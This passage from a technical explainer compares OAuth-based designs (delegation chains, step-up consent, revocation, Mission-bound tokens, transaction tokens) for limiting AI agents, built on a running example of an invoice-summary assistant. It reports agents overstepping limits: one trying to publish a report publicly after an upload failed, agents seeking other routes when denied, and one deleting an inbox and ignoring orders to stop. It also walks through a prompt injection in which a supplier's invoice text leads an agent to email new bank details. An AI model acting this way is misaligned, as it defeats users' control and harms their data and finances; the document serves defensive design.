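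Liu and colleagues propose their `delegation_chain` claim as a format for this purpose. With it, the freight company's server could check how Mara's authority reached the invoice agent before issuing its own token. Hop proofs are harder to carry over into a new token. If a server changes Mara's identifier while adding a new agent, McGuinness forbids it to include that agent's proof, because the identifier the agent signed no longer matches the one in the token.

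Prasad and colleagues let the companies reveal the whole chain, a selection of it, or only the current actor. Revealing less protects the employer's privacy, but it also limits the rules the freight company can apply. For example, the company can't refuse requests that passed through a certain agent if it never sees that agent's name. Their design also gives each workflow one identifier from start to finish, which could help investigators at both companies match entries in their logs.

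### The bank-details email with a perfect record

Suppose Mara's company adopts the strictest of these designs, every agent signs its own step, and nobody steals a key. The record for the 09:25 email about Harbour Metals' bank details then shows a correctly signed path from Mara to the assistant to the mail agent.

That path is the same in all four versions of the email because the delegation happened in each. McGuinness states that a proof shows only that the agent's key was used to sign, not what anyone intended. Prasad and colleagues likewise leave the safety of a request's contents out of their design's scope.

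In the injected case, the record also omits the invoice agent, which read the supplier's paragraph and included it in its report. That agent sent its report to the assistant and never exchanged a token to reach the mail system, so it doesn't belong in the mail agent's chain. Liu and colleagues cover only chains without branches, and Prasad and colleagues don't define how separate branches of a task rejoin. An investigator who started from the mail agent's token would need the assistant's logs to find out where the new bank details came from.

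*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that auditors need to connect what the user intended with the delegation, the authorization and what the agents then did. Signed chains record the delegation and part of the authorization. To judge the email at 09:25, the investigator would also need to know what Mara had asked for and whether she still wanted it by then.

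## What happens when the agent changes its plan

An agent's plan and Mara's wishes can both change after the authorization server issues a token. Neither change alters the token, and the mail and accounting systems may never receive notice of it.

### Grant, plan and execution

The grant is the access that Mara, or an administrator on her behalf, has approved. The plan is the set of steps the orchestrator intends to take, and the execution is the calls the agents actually make.

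An AI agent usually gets its grant before it has a plan, unlike the monthly reporting tool, whose plan was already fixed. Mara connects the assistant to the accounting and mail systems and later asks for a summary. The orchestrator chooses its steps only after she asks, and it may revise them after every result, so the grant has to cover plans that don't exist yet.

The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft on agents, says OAuth mainly assumes that a user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Agent IAM Is Not Service IAM*, argues that this assumption fails because an agent decides what to do based on prompts, documents and tool results that never reach the authorization server. The post offers no data, but its argument follows from how the agent loop works.

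Suppose the assistant holds `invoices.read` and `mail.send`, and its email to the finance director bounces because the mailbox is full. The orchestrator instead sends the summary to a shared finance address that twenty people read. The scope `mail.send` covers any recipient, so the mail system accepts the message and nobody makes a new authorization decision.

Now suppose the orchestrator changes its plan to include delivery dates in the summary. Reading them from the purchasing system requires the `orders.read` scope, which the assistant doesn't have. The assistant has to request it from the authorization server, which makes a new authorization decision.

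Mara would probably care more about the twenty readers than the delivery dates. But OAuth requires a new decision only when a plan goes beyond the existing scopes, regardless of how important the change is.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a real example of an agent changing its plan. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A separate automated check blocked the attempt. Anthropic doesn't describe the credentials involved, but if they had allowed publishing, a scope check would not have stopped Claude.

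Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying inside the permitted workspace. The study also notes that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. If the company refuses `orders.read`, the orchestrator might use `mail.read`, if it has that permission, to search Mara's mailbox for delivery notes, which she may not expect.

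### When the plan needs a new permission

Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's program that lacks a scope should request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the missing one. The server's error message should list every scope the call needs, so the program has to ask only once. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the program should treat the refusal as permanent.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, points out that OAuth has had this kind of step-up authorization for years. Some clients still handle it badly. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that adding one scope required logging out completely and consenting again.

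The procedure also has no step that removes a scope. Once the assistant has read the delivery dates, it can keep `orders.read` for the rest of the session.

The company has to choose who decides whether the agent gets the new permission:

| Method | Excess authority | Interruptions | Delay | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant broadly in advance | high, because agents hold access that most tasks never use | none | none | the agent can keep working until its token expires |
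| Ask the user during the task | low, if the user reads the request | one for each new permission | until the user answers | the task waits if the user is away |
| Let the server decide by policy | moderate, because the server grants anything the policy allows | none, unless the policy refers the request to the user | one request to the server | the task waits if the server is down |

Microsoft's agent identities support more than one of these approaches. Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* explains how an administrator can approve permissions in advance, either for every agent created from a blueprint or for one agent on behalf of all the company's users. It also describes an agent that sends the user a consent link in a chat message, though following the link only records the user's consent. According to Microsoft's description of the OBO flow for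 agents, a blueprint can't start an interactive authorization flow itself, so it has to receive the user's token from a client application and exchange it.

Auth0 relies on policy, which avoids interruptions, but the server still can't determine the reason for a request. It receives the same request for `payments.write` whether the instruction to pay a bill came from Mara or from a supplier's invoice.

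A mixture makes the most sense for Mara's company. The policy could grant `orders.read` immediately, because Mara is already allowed to read orders, and ask her to approve `payments.write`. An agent that can also send mail could leak what it reads, so the company should limit automatic grants to data that would do little damage if it leaked.

### Sub-agents found during the task

The orchestrator may also be unable to predict which sub-agents it will need. In the mailing-list discussion of delegation chain splicing, Ayesha Dissanayaka gave the example of a specialised medical coding agent that the main agent discovers only while carrying out a request. Another trusted agent may also have to take over if the first fails or is overloaded. Mara would have to foresee all of this to approve the whole chain in advance.

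Dissanayaka was replying to the report on delegation chain splicing, and proposed an intermediate consent step. If one of Mara's invoices turned out to be in Polish, it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator finds that it needs a translation agent.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token that the translation agent can exchange.
3. The server checks its policy or sends Mara a notification and waits for her answer.
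4. If the answer is yes, the server issues a token with the translation agent as its audience. It may also name that agent in `may_act`.
5. The translation agent exchanges this token for one that the accounting system accepts.

This moves the decision to when the orchestrator has chosen an agent. Mara's approval still covers only the agent and its scopes, so the translation agent can later change its plan within those scopes.

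The extra step also slows the task down. If five agents pass work along a chain, the task waits for five decisions in turn. A policy check may take a fraction of a second, but a notification could go unanswered until Mara returns from lunch.

### How carefully people answer permission requests

Asking Mara protects her only if she considers the question. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few users paid attention to or understood the permissions apps requested at installation. The paper adds a problem specific to agents, that the facts a user needs may lie outside the action on the screen. A request to send an email about new bank details wouldn't show Mara that the idea came from a paragraph in a supplier's invoice.

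Anthropic tested whether users would refuse a dangerous permission request, with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the research company running the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

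The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Mara would. But the stakes were equally low early and late in a session, so low stakes don't explain why refusals became rarer. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check its default.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But people may also find it easier to judge a whole plan than a single command.

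Some products have adopted plan approval for this reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives Devin, a software-writing agent, as an example. The method works well until the agent changes the plan. If Mara approves "email the summary to the finance director", her approval shouldn't cover sending it to the shared address, so the assistant's program has to detect the change and ask her again.

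Asking users for approval too often can also lead them to stop answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests encourage users to choose "remember my approval", which turns a request made during the task into broad permission for future actions.

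Fewer requests don't necessarily produce better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

| | User approves every action | Automated check comes first | User sets standing rules |
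|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

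The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. Yan also did not randomly assign everyone in the standing-rules group. The difference between that group and the automated check was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the study gives a company little reason to expect that rules written by users will solve the problem.

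The company should therefore ask only about a few consequential changes and describe the effect of each one. Mara can judge a request better when it reads "Send the invoice summary to twenty people?" than when it reads "Allow `mail.send`?"

### Mara cancels at 10:05

The user can also change the plan by cancelling the task, but the cancellation may not reach every token that the agents obtained for it. RFC 8693 describes token exchange as a "one-time event" that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. Renewing the old token doesn't extend the new one, and revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new one either, because the RFC leaves it to each implementation whether to pass on revocations.

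Suppose Mara asks the assistant to tell 60 suppliers when the company will pay them:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:58 | Mara gives the assistant the task. |
| 10:00 | The mail agent exchanges the assistant's token for one with `mail.send`, valid until 11:00. It starts sending one email a minute. |
| 10:05 | Mara notices that the payment dates are wrong and cancels, just before the sixth email. |
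| 10:05 | The assistant stops, and the authorization server revokes the assistant's token. |
| 10:05 to 10:59 | The mail agent keeps working and sends 55 more emails. |
| 11:00 | The mail agent's token expires. |

A well-built mail agent would stop when it learned of the cancellation, but the notice might get lost or the agent might ignore it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

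Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that even the standard ways to cancel a remote task are only requests to stop. A service can acknowledge the cancellation and still be working on the task. Mara therefore needs the mail system to reject the emails even if the mail agent keeps trying to send them.

Several measures could change the timeline. The table is based on the assumption that the authorization server has received Mara's cancellation and applies it to the mail agent's token too.

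| Measure | What happens after 10:05 | Emails sent after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| None | The token works until 11:00. | 55 |
| Ten-minute tokens | The token expires at 10:10 and the server refuses to replace it. | 5 |
| A status check on every call | The mail system learns at 10:05 that the token is inactive. | 0 |
| A status check with answers cached for five minutes | The mail system relies on its 10:04 answer until 10:09. | 4 |
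| A revocation signal that takes two minutes | The mail system learns of the cancellation at 10:07. | 2 |

**Caching** lets the mail agent go an hour without contacting the authorization server. Auth0 recommends keeping an exchanged token for its whole lifetime, because repeated exchanges add delay and may exceed the server's rate limit. If the mail agent requested a new token for each email, the server could refuse a request at 10:05. That would restrain an honest agent, but a compromised one could keep using its old token until it expired at 11:00.

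**Short lifetimes** limit a compromised agent too. Ten-minute tokens would require six exchanges over the hour instead of one. Short lifetimes work only if the server knows that Mara has cancelled. If the server checks only the signature and expiry time of the token the mail agent presents, it will issue a new one at 10:10 as long as the presented token hasn't expired.

**Refresh tokens** can undo the benefit of a short lifetime. Jones and colleagues say a server typically won't issue one after an exchange, but may do so if the agent has to continue while the user is absent. The mail agent could then renew its access by sending only the refresh token, without the assistant's original token. It could continue past 11:00 unless the server has revoked the refresh token or checks that Mara's approval still stands. If the server revoked only the refresh token at 10:05, an hour-long access token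 would still be valid until 11:00.

**Introspection** is OAuth's name for the status check in the table. The mail system checks with the authorization server whether a token is still active, so it no longer validates tokens on its own. If the authorization server goes down, the mail system must either reject valid emails or accept tokens it can't check.

The mail system can apply stricter checks to some calls than to others. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking credentials, sets a maximum age for each piece of status information according to the risk. Mara's company could require a live status check before the agent emails a supplier, but accept a five-minute-old result before it searches her mailbox.

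**Pushed revocation signals** let the authorization server notify the mail system of the cancellation, and the mail system then rejects the token until it expires. Ordinary calls need no extra request, but a signal can arrive late or not at all. If the company also used ten-minute tokens, a lost signal would lead to at most five unwanted emails in this example. This combination seems a better default for the company than a live check on every call.

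### Limits on the number of uses

A company could also limit how many calls a token can be used for. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that such limits reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120 compared with time limits, and concludes that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents". The figure comes from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), whose evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Tallam's.

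Parakhin simulated four revocation methods, measuring time in abstract units called ticks. In the formulas below, v is the number of operations an agent performs per tick.

| Method | Most operations possible after revocation | Result with customer records | Average result in banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 |
| Periodic status check | v × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 |
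| Expiry | v × token lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Limit of n uses | n for each permission | 50 | 32.3 |

The factor of 120 comes from the scenario with customer records. One agent performed 100 operations per tick, and the simulated server revoked its access at the start. A token with a lifetime of 60 ticks allowed 100 × 60 = 6,000 further operations, while a limit of 50 uses allowed 50. The ratio depends entirely on these settings. A lifetime of one tick would have allowed 100 operations, making the factor two.

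In the banking scenario, ten agents worked much more slowly, and use limits did slightly worse than expiry on average. A third scenario produced a factor of 184, but its time-limited tokens could never expire, because they lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300.

The simulation's 120-fold advantage for use limits therefore doesn't apply generally. The useful result is the formula, which shows that a use limit caps the damage however fast the agent works. At one email a minute, a limit of ten uses would end the mail agent's access at 10:10, just as a ten-minute token would. If the agent sped up to 100 emails a minute after the cancellation, the ten-minute token would allow 500 more emails, while the ten-use token would allow five because the agent had already used the other five.

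In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own uses of a token to determine when to request a new one, but a compromised agent could ignore the count. The mail system would have to count instead, and if it runs on several machines, they would need a shared record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that retries also complicate the count. If a purchase times out, the agent may not know whether it succeeded, and trying again could buy a second item.

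### Work already under way

Checking the token's status on every call can still miss a revocation if the call schedules work for later. Suppose the mail agent had submitted all 60 emails at 10:00 and asked the mail system to send one each minute. The mail system would have checked the token 60 times at 10:00, when it was valid. Unless it checked again before sending each email, it would keep sending them after the token was revoked at 10:05.

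Zhu and Wang propose a way to close this gap between checking authority and using it. In Mara's company, it would work as follows:

1. The authorization server records the cancellation and stops issuing tokens that depend on the cancelled grant.
2. The mail system installs a barrier that rejects any remaining action that depends on it, including scheduled emails.
3. The connected systems account for work that was in transit between them.
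4. A verifier reports that the cancelled authority can cause no further effects, that some of it is still active, or that the evidence is insufficient.

The barrier doesn't require the company to shut down the mail agent. If the agent is also sending messages for the treasurer under a separate grant, that work can continue.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing authority. Adding the barrier blocked the action. The tests covered 17 cases and used no real outside services, and the proofs assume that the company has registered every route by which an agent can act. If an outside mail service offered no way to inspect or stop its queue, the verifier wouldn't have enough evidence, and waiting longer wouldn't turn that result into a success.

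None of these measures can recall the five emails that suppliers had received by 10:05. Revocation also cannot remove information from an agent's prompt. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access. Mara's assistant could still use the wrong payment dates in its next task unless its program clears them from the prompt.

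## Tying tokens to an approved task

Mara asks for one summary, but her agents may need several tokens to produce it, and OAuth keeps no record that those tokens belong to the same task. When she cancels, the authorization server has to work out which tokens to revoke. It also receives no signal when the task is finished. Under several proposals, the server would keep a record of the task and tie each token to it.

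### Permission for particular invoices

The scope `invoices.read` covers every invoice Mara may see. OAuth already has a standard way to be more exact, called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), which the IETF published in 2023. The client sends a parameter named `authorization_details` with a list of structured entries, and the authorization server can copy the entries it grants into the token. An entry for Mara's invoices might look like this:

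```json
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "locations": ["https://accounting.example"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "status": "unpaid",
  "issued_from": "2026-07-01",
  "issued_to": "2026-09-30"
}
```

Every entry needs a `type`, which determines what else it can contain. The standard defines `locations` and `actions` for general use. Mara's company would define the type `invoice_access` and the last three fields itself, and its accounting system would have to enforce them. The IETF keeps no central list of types, so another company's accounting system probably wouldn't recognise this one.

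The dates in the entry limit which invoices the agent may read, but not when it may read them. After the finance director has the summary, the agent can keep using the token until it expires, and can use a refresh token to get another with the same entry. The token for the mail system has its own entry, and neither entry shows that the two tokens are for the same job.

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, finds that none of OAuth's other objects represents the task. A token's identifier refers only to that token. A consent record proves that somebody approved something, but it doesn't govern the work that follows.

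### A record of the task

McGuinness proposes that the authorization server store a Mission, a record of one approved task, the access it needs and whether it is still active. In Mara's company it would work like this:

1. The assistant sends the server a structured description of the task, called a Mission Intent.
2. The server works out which permissions the task needs. These form the Authority Set.
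3. Mara reads the permissions and approves them.
4. The server stores the Mission with two hashes, one of the Intent and one of the Authority Set.
5. Each token for the task carries some or all of those permissions, plus a `mission` claim that refers to the record.
6. When the Mission expires or somebody revokes it, the server stops issuing tokens for it.

The Intent takes the place of a bare list of scopes:

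```json
{
  "goal": "Email the finance director a summary of last quarter's unpaid supplier invoices.",
  "resources": ["https://accounting.example", "https://mail.example"],
  "constraints": [
    "Read only unpaid invoices issued from July to September 2026.",
    "Send mail only inside the company."
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-05T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The Intent must include the goal, the resources and the expiry time. The assistant may also list success criteria, which the server shows to the approver but can't use to grant access. The assistant sends the Intent straight to the server instead of through Mara's browser, and the server must treat it as an untrusted proposal.

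From this Intent the server produces entries in the format of RFC 9396, with a type that McGuinness defines:

| | Accounting system | Mail system |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `invoices.read` | `mail.send` |
| Constraints | issued from 1 July to 30 September; unpaid | recipient within the company's domain |
| Delegation | AI agents, one step from the assistant | AI agents, one step from the assistant |

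The draft defines a few constraints that all servers should interpret the same way: the largest amount per action, the earliest and latest issue dates, the tenant (one customer's part of a shared system) and the recipient's domain. "Unpaid" isn't among them, so Mara's company would have to define it. A resource server that follows the draft must refuse a request if it can't enforce all the constraints, because ignoring one would widen the agent's access. But an older server that reads only scopes would accept the token and ignore the dates.

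The domain constraint would still let the mail agent send the summary to the shared finance address that twenty people read. To prevent that, the company would need its own constraint that names the finance director.

The approval screen must show the permissions as well as the goal, because the two aren't guaranteed to match. It must also show the assistant's text separately from the server's list, so that Mara doesn't mistake a cleverly worded goal for a permission. If the permissions change while she is reading, the server must ask for her approval again. An administrator can approve for her, in which case the record identifies both of them.

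The server computes both hashes in the same way. It wraps the object with a label for its kind and the server's own address, writes the result in a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and applies the standard function SHA-256:

hash = SHA-256(canonical form of {kind, server, object})

Altering the stored task or permissions later would produce a different hash. The label prevents a hash of the task from being used as a hash of the permissions, and the address ties each hash to one server.

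The hashes are separate because they have different uses. The permissions hash goes into every token, while the Intent hash stays in the record for auditors. A token often contains only part of the Authority Set, and a resource server can't recompute the permissions hash from that part alone. It enforces the entries in the token and can log the hash for a later audit.

### How a Mission ends

A Mission is active, revoked or expired. The server must confirm that the Mission is active whenever it issues a token, including after a refresh or a token exchange. RFC 8693 does not link an exchanged token to an approval in this way.

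No token may outlast the Mission's expiry time, but revoking a Mission doesn't cancel tokens that agents already hold. McGuinness therefore recommends short lifetimes and uses five minutes in the examples. If tokens lasted five minutes and the Mission was revoked when Mara cancelled, the mail agent writing to 60 suppliers could send at most five more emails, instead of 55. The authorization server can also include the Mission's state in its response to a token status check.

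The basic design has no state for a finished task. If the mail agent sends the summary at 09:40, the Mission stays active until somebody revokes it or it expires at 17:00. A companion draft, which companies don't have to implement, adds ways to pause a Mission and mark it complete.

### The read entry and the write entry

McGuinness illustrates delegation with an agent that reconciles a quarter's invoices and posts small corrections. The approved agent may read invoices from that quarter and write journal entries of up to $500. It then passes some of the work to a sub-agent called `tool-runner-7`, which obtains its own token through a token exchange:

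| | Approved agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the quarter's invoices | yes | yes |
| Write journal entries up to $500 | yes | no |
| `sub` | the user | the user |
| `client_id` | the approved agent | the approved agent |
| `act` | none | `tool-runner-7` |
| Key that the token is tied to | the approved agent's | the sub-agent's |
| Hash of the permissions | same in both | same in both |

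The server drops the write entry because it has no `delegation` field, which an agent needs to pass an entry on. The read entry's `delegation` field allows AI agents up to two steps from the approved agent, so an agent three steps away would lose this entry too. The server establishes each agent's identity and type itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

This requires more than attenuation, which a sub-agent would satisfy even with a full copy of the orchestrator's permissions. It would also close the gap in Keycloak's default settings that could give the invoice agent `payments.write`. The server would refuse the request because the Authority Set for Mara's summary doesn't include a payment.

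An older resource server that logs `client_id` and ignores `act` will attribute the sub-agent's calls to the approved agent, because `client_id` always identifies that agent. The step limit restricts only the length of a chain, so an orchestrator could give the read entry to fifty sub-agents, each one step away, unless the company lists which agents may receive it.

### Why more access needs a new approval

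To add delivery dates to Mara's summary, the orchestrator again needs `orders.read`. Under a Mission, the server must refuse to add this scope, because the purchasing system isn't in the Authority Set. It must also refuse a new action, a later expiry time or a looser constraint. The assistant has to propose a new Mission, or a successor to the current one, and somebody has to approve it.

Mara approved a specific list of permissions. If the server could add to that list during the task, her approval would cover permissions she had never seen, and text in a supplier's invoice could lead the agent to ask for more access and get it. If the list is fixed, that text can still influence how the agent uses its permissions, but it can't add any.

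A proposal for a successor Mission deserves more suspicion than the original proposal. The assistant writes the first Intent before it has read any invoices. By the time it asks for more access, its prompt may contain text from suppliers, which can affect what it requests and how it explains the request to Mara.

New approvals also interrupt people, but a server can reduce the interruptions by describing access with rules instead of lists. McGuinness gives the example of reconciling a customer's ledger, where nobody knows in advance which invoices the agent will need. The server can limit the agent to that customer, a maximum amount and a period of time. A company could go too far and approve one broad Mission for everything the assistant does, which would bring back the standing access that Missions are meant to replace. The draft recommends a separate Mission for each task.

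### Turning a sentence into permissions

A Mission is only as good as its list of permissions. Almost every part of Mara's request leaves something to decide:

| Mara's words | Likely permission | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "last quarter's" | invoices between two dates | calendar or financial quarter; date of issue or date due |
| "unpaid" | invoices with a certain status | whether disputed and part-paid invoices count |
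| "summarise" | read invoices | whether the agent needs attachments and bank details |
| "email" | send mail | a single message, or corrections and replies too |
| "finance director" | one recipient | the person, a deputy or the office's shared address |

The draft can't express some limits, even when Mara knows what they should be. It can limit how many tokens the server issues for a Mission, but not how many emails the agent sends with them. An experimental companion draft covers limits of that kind.

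The assistant first interprets the sentence to write the Intent, and McGuinness leaves the method out of scope. The authorization server then derives permissions from the Intent under its own policy, so two servers may grant different permissions for the same Intent. McGuinness considers this acceptable because companies already grant different access for the same scope name.

The server can generate the permissions from the text, perhaps with a language model. Alternatively, the assistant can include exact entries in the Intent, and the server can narrow them. Narrowing must always give the same result for the same Intent and policy version, so that an auditor can repeat it. A server that generates permissions from text can't guarantee the same result, so it should record its inputs for later review. McGuinness prefers narrowing wherever products from different vendors must give consistent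 results.

Narrowing makes the server's part easier to check, but it leaves interpretation of the task to the assistant, which the permissions are supposed to restrict. Suppose the assistant proposes `mail.read` to look up the finance director's address. The company's policy may well allow it, because Mara can read her own mail. But the approval screen may be the only place where anyone checks whether summarizing invoices requires that access.

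Templates would help with routine work. An administrator could define an "invoice summary" task once, and Mara would fill in the dates and the recipient. McGuinness mentions a shared registry of such templates as future work. For Mara's company, this looks like a safer start than asking a model to write permissions. Templates won't help with unusual requests, however, which are often why people use an agent. The draft includes test values for its hashes but no measurements of how often a server derives the right permissions.

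### The bank-details email under a Mission

The 09:25 email about Harbour Metals' new bank details had four possible histories. Suppose each of Mara's requests became a Mission of its own, with five-minute tokens:

| Case | Does the mail system accept the email? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | yes | The Mission permits mail to the finance director. |
| Injected | yes | The Mission for the summary permits mail to the finance director too. |
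| Mistaken | no | Mara asked for a draft, so the Mission permits saving drafts but not sending. |
| Withdrawn | no | The server revoked the Mission at 09:20, and the last token has expired. |

Tying tokens to an approved task is real progress, because with an ordinary OBO token the result was the same in all four cases. But it works in the mistaken case only if the server derives the right permissions, and in the withdrawn case only if Mara's instruction to stop reaches the server.

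The injected email still gets through because the authorization server doesn't evaluate individual calls. McGuinness acknowledges that an agent can use its permissions freely while a Mission is active. The draft treats this as acceptable for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, and calls for separate checks at run time when an agent's actions have serious consequences.

A Mission doesn't control where information goes either. It can let an agent read confidential records and write documents, but it can't forbid the agent from copying the records into the documents. According to McGuinness, prompt injection is dangerous when an agent combines private data, untrusted text and a way to contact outsiders, and a Mission mainly reduces the private data. This slightly understates the design's protection, since the domain constraint would stop the mail agent from writing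 to an outside address if the mail system enforced it. The agent could still email any supplier's details to people within the company.

The hashes show what the server recorded as approved, but they don't show that Mara understood it or that her screen displayed it accurately. A faulty screen could show her a narrower list than the server stored, and the basic design would not record the difference. Another companion draft adds a hash of the text that the server recorded as shown to her, but even this can't prove what appeared on her screen.

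### Transaction tokens

The OAuth working group has adopted a design that protects the details of a request after it arrives. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe short-lived tokens for calls between services inside one company or other trusted area. In their example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares:

1. The company's outer gateway receives the order with the customer's access token.
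2. It sends that token and the details of the order to an internal transaction token service.
3. This service returns a signed token with the customer's identity, a transaction identifier and the details "buy, Microsoft, 100".
4. Each internal service checks the token and passes it on unchanged.

An attacker who takes over a service in the middle of the chain can't change the number of shares in the token without invalidating the signature. The token lasts for minutes at most, and services can't use it as an access token or to log in. Its scope should describe the purpose of the transaction as narrowly as possible.

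Mara's mail system could use a transaction token for the 09:25 email. The gateway would supply the recipient and the text, and the services that archive and deliver the message could verify that nobody had altered them. But the gateway gets these details from the mail agent's call, which is identical in all four cases, so if the supplier's paragraph prompted the email, the token protects the supplier's wording from alteration.

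The company could create the token earlier, when Mara's own request reaches the assistant. The recorded details would then come from her. But the design is poorly suited to this, because an agent may work for longer than a few minutes and doesn't yet know which calls it will make. A service can request a replacement token, which may add details or reduce the scope but can't change the user or the transaction identifier. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacing tokens may defeat the tokens' main purpose.

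*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) nevertheless makes replacement a normal step whenever an agent calls another service. Each replacement token keeps the original user and the agent that obtained the original access token, records the current agent, and adds one to a count of the agents involved. It can also carry the lowest trust rating of any agent so far, so an unverified outside agent can't gain a better rating by sending its request through a trusted internal one. The mail system would have more information about who had handled Mara's request, but still none about what she had approved.

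### AAuth and Agentic JWT

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol in which each agent has its own signing key and a "person server" handles authorization for the user. The protocol can also tie authorization to a mission. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) described the process in April. The agent proposes what it intends to do, an authority approves the proposal and may add to it, and every later authorization takes the mission into account. The September version of the main protocol includes missions as an optional layer.

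An early version of AAuth described the mission mainly in prose, with an optional list of tools. Hardt still defends the choice not to make missions a policy language. Prose can express limits such as "send only the summary", which none of the constraints in Mission-Bound Authorization can. However, each server has to interpret the prose itself, and two servers may disagree. A program can compare two structured entries by rule, but it can't prove that a sub-agent's permissions fall within a paragraph of text. Structured entries are therefore the better basis for automatic checks, though the prose is still useful to the person who approves those entries.

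*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties a token to the user's intent and the agent's configuration. The agent's identity includes a hash of its prompt, tools and settings, and the token can name a particular step in a workflow. If somebody gave Mara's mail agent new tools, the hash would change, but the name in an ordinary `act` claim would not. A paragraph in an invoice wouldn't change the hash, because it arrives as data during the task. Tying tokens to steps works better for a fixed workflow than for a plan that the orchestrator keeps revising.

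### What each proposal binds, and its status

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine existing standards, including OAuth and transaction tokens, for agents, without proposing a new kind of token. Each agent gets an identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a key. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal them. According to McGuinness, this draft names the agent's mission but leaves open how to translate it into permissions, a gap that Mission-Bound Authorization is meant to fill.

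Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. A working-group document has more weight, because the group has agreed to develop it together.

| Proposal | What it binds | Who fixes it | When it can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | a token to detailed permissions | the authorization server, from the client's request | with a new grant | published standard |
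| Missions in OAuth, by McGuinness | all tokens for a task to one list of permissions | the server derives it and a person approves it | only with a new approval | individual draft of July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | internal calls to the details of one request | the transaction token service | a replacement can add details or narrow the scope | working-group document |
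| The version for agents, by Raut | the same, plus the agents involved | the same service | agent details change at each handover | individual draft, due to expire on 23 November 2026 |
| AAuth missions, by Hardt | an agent's authorizations to an approved proposal | the agent proposes and an authority approves | through a mission update | individual draft of September 2026 |
| Agentic JWT | a token to the user's intent and the agent's configuration | the developer, for the configuration | when the developer changes the agent | research proposal with a prototype |
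| Agent authentication guide, by Kasselman and colleagues | an agent's identifier to a key | the company's identity system | credentials renew regularly; the identifier stays | individual draft of July 2026 |

By August 2026, the working group had reached consensus on transaction tokens and planned to submit them in December to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards. Transaction tokens are closer to approval than the other proposals that are not yet standards, but they don't record what the user asked an agent to do.

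### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Kasselman and colleagues argue that many efforts on agent security reinvent existing mechanisms, often unknowingly, which could lead to incompatible products and a lot of duplicated work. They treat an agent as another workload, a running piece of software that needs an identity, credentials and permission, and say OAuth already supplies much of that. They work for companies such as OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and Ping Identity, so they have experience running such systems at scale, and some of their employers also sell products built on OAuth.

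Hardt, the editor of OAuth 2.0, argues for a new protocol called AAuth. He objects that an OAuth client has no identity of its own. A client identifier issued by Google isn't valid at GitHub, so a developer has to register the same program at each service. That was manageable when developers knew in advance which services their software would call, but an agent may find a service only during a task. In AAuth, an agent publishes its key at a known address, so a service can verify an agent it has never dealt with.

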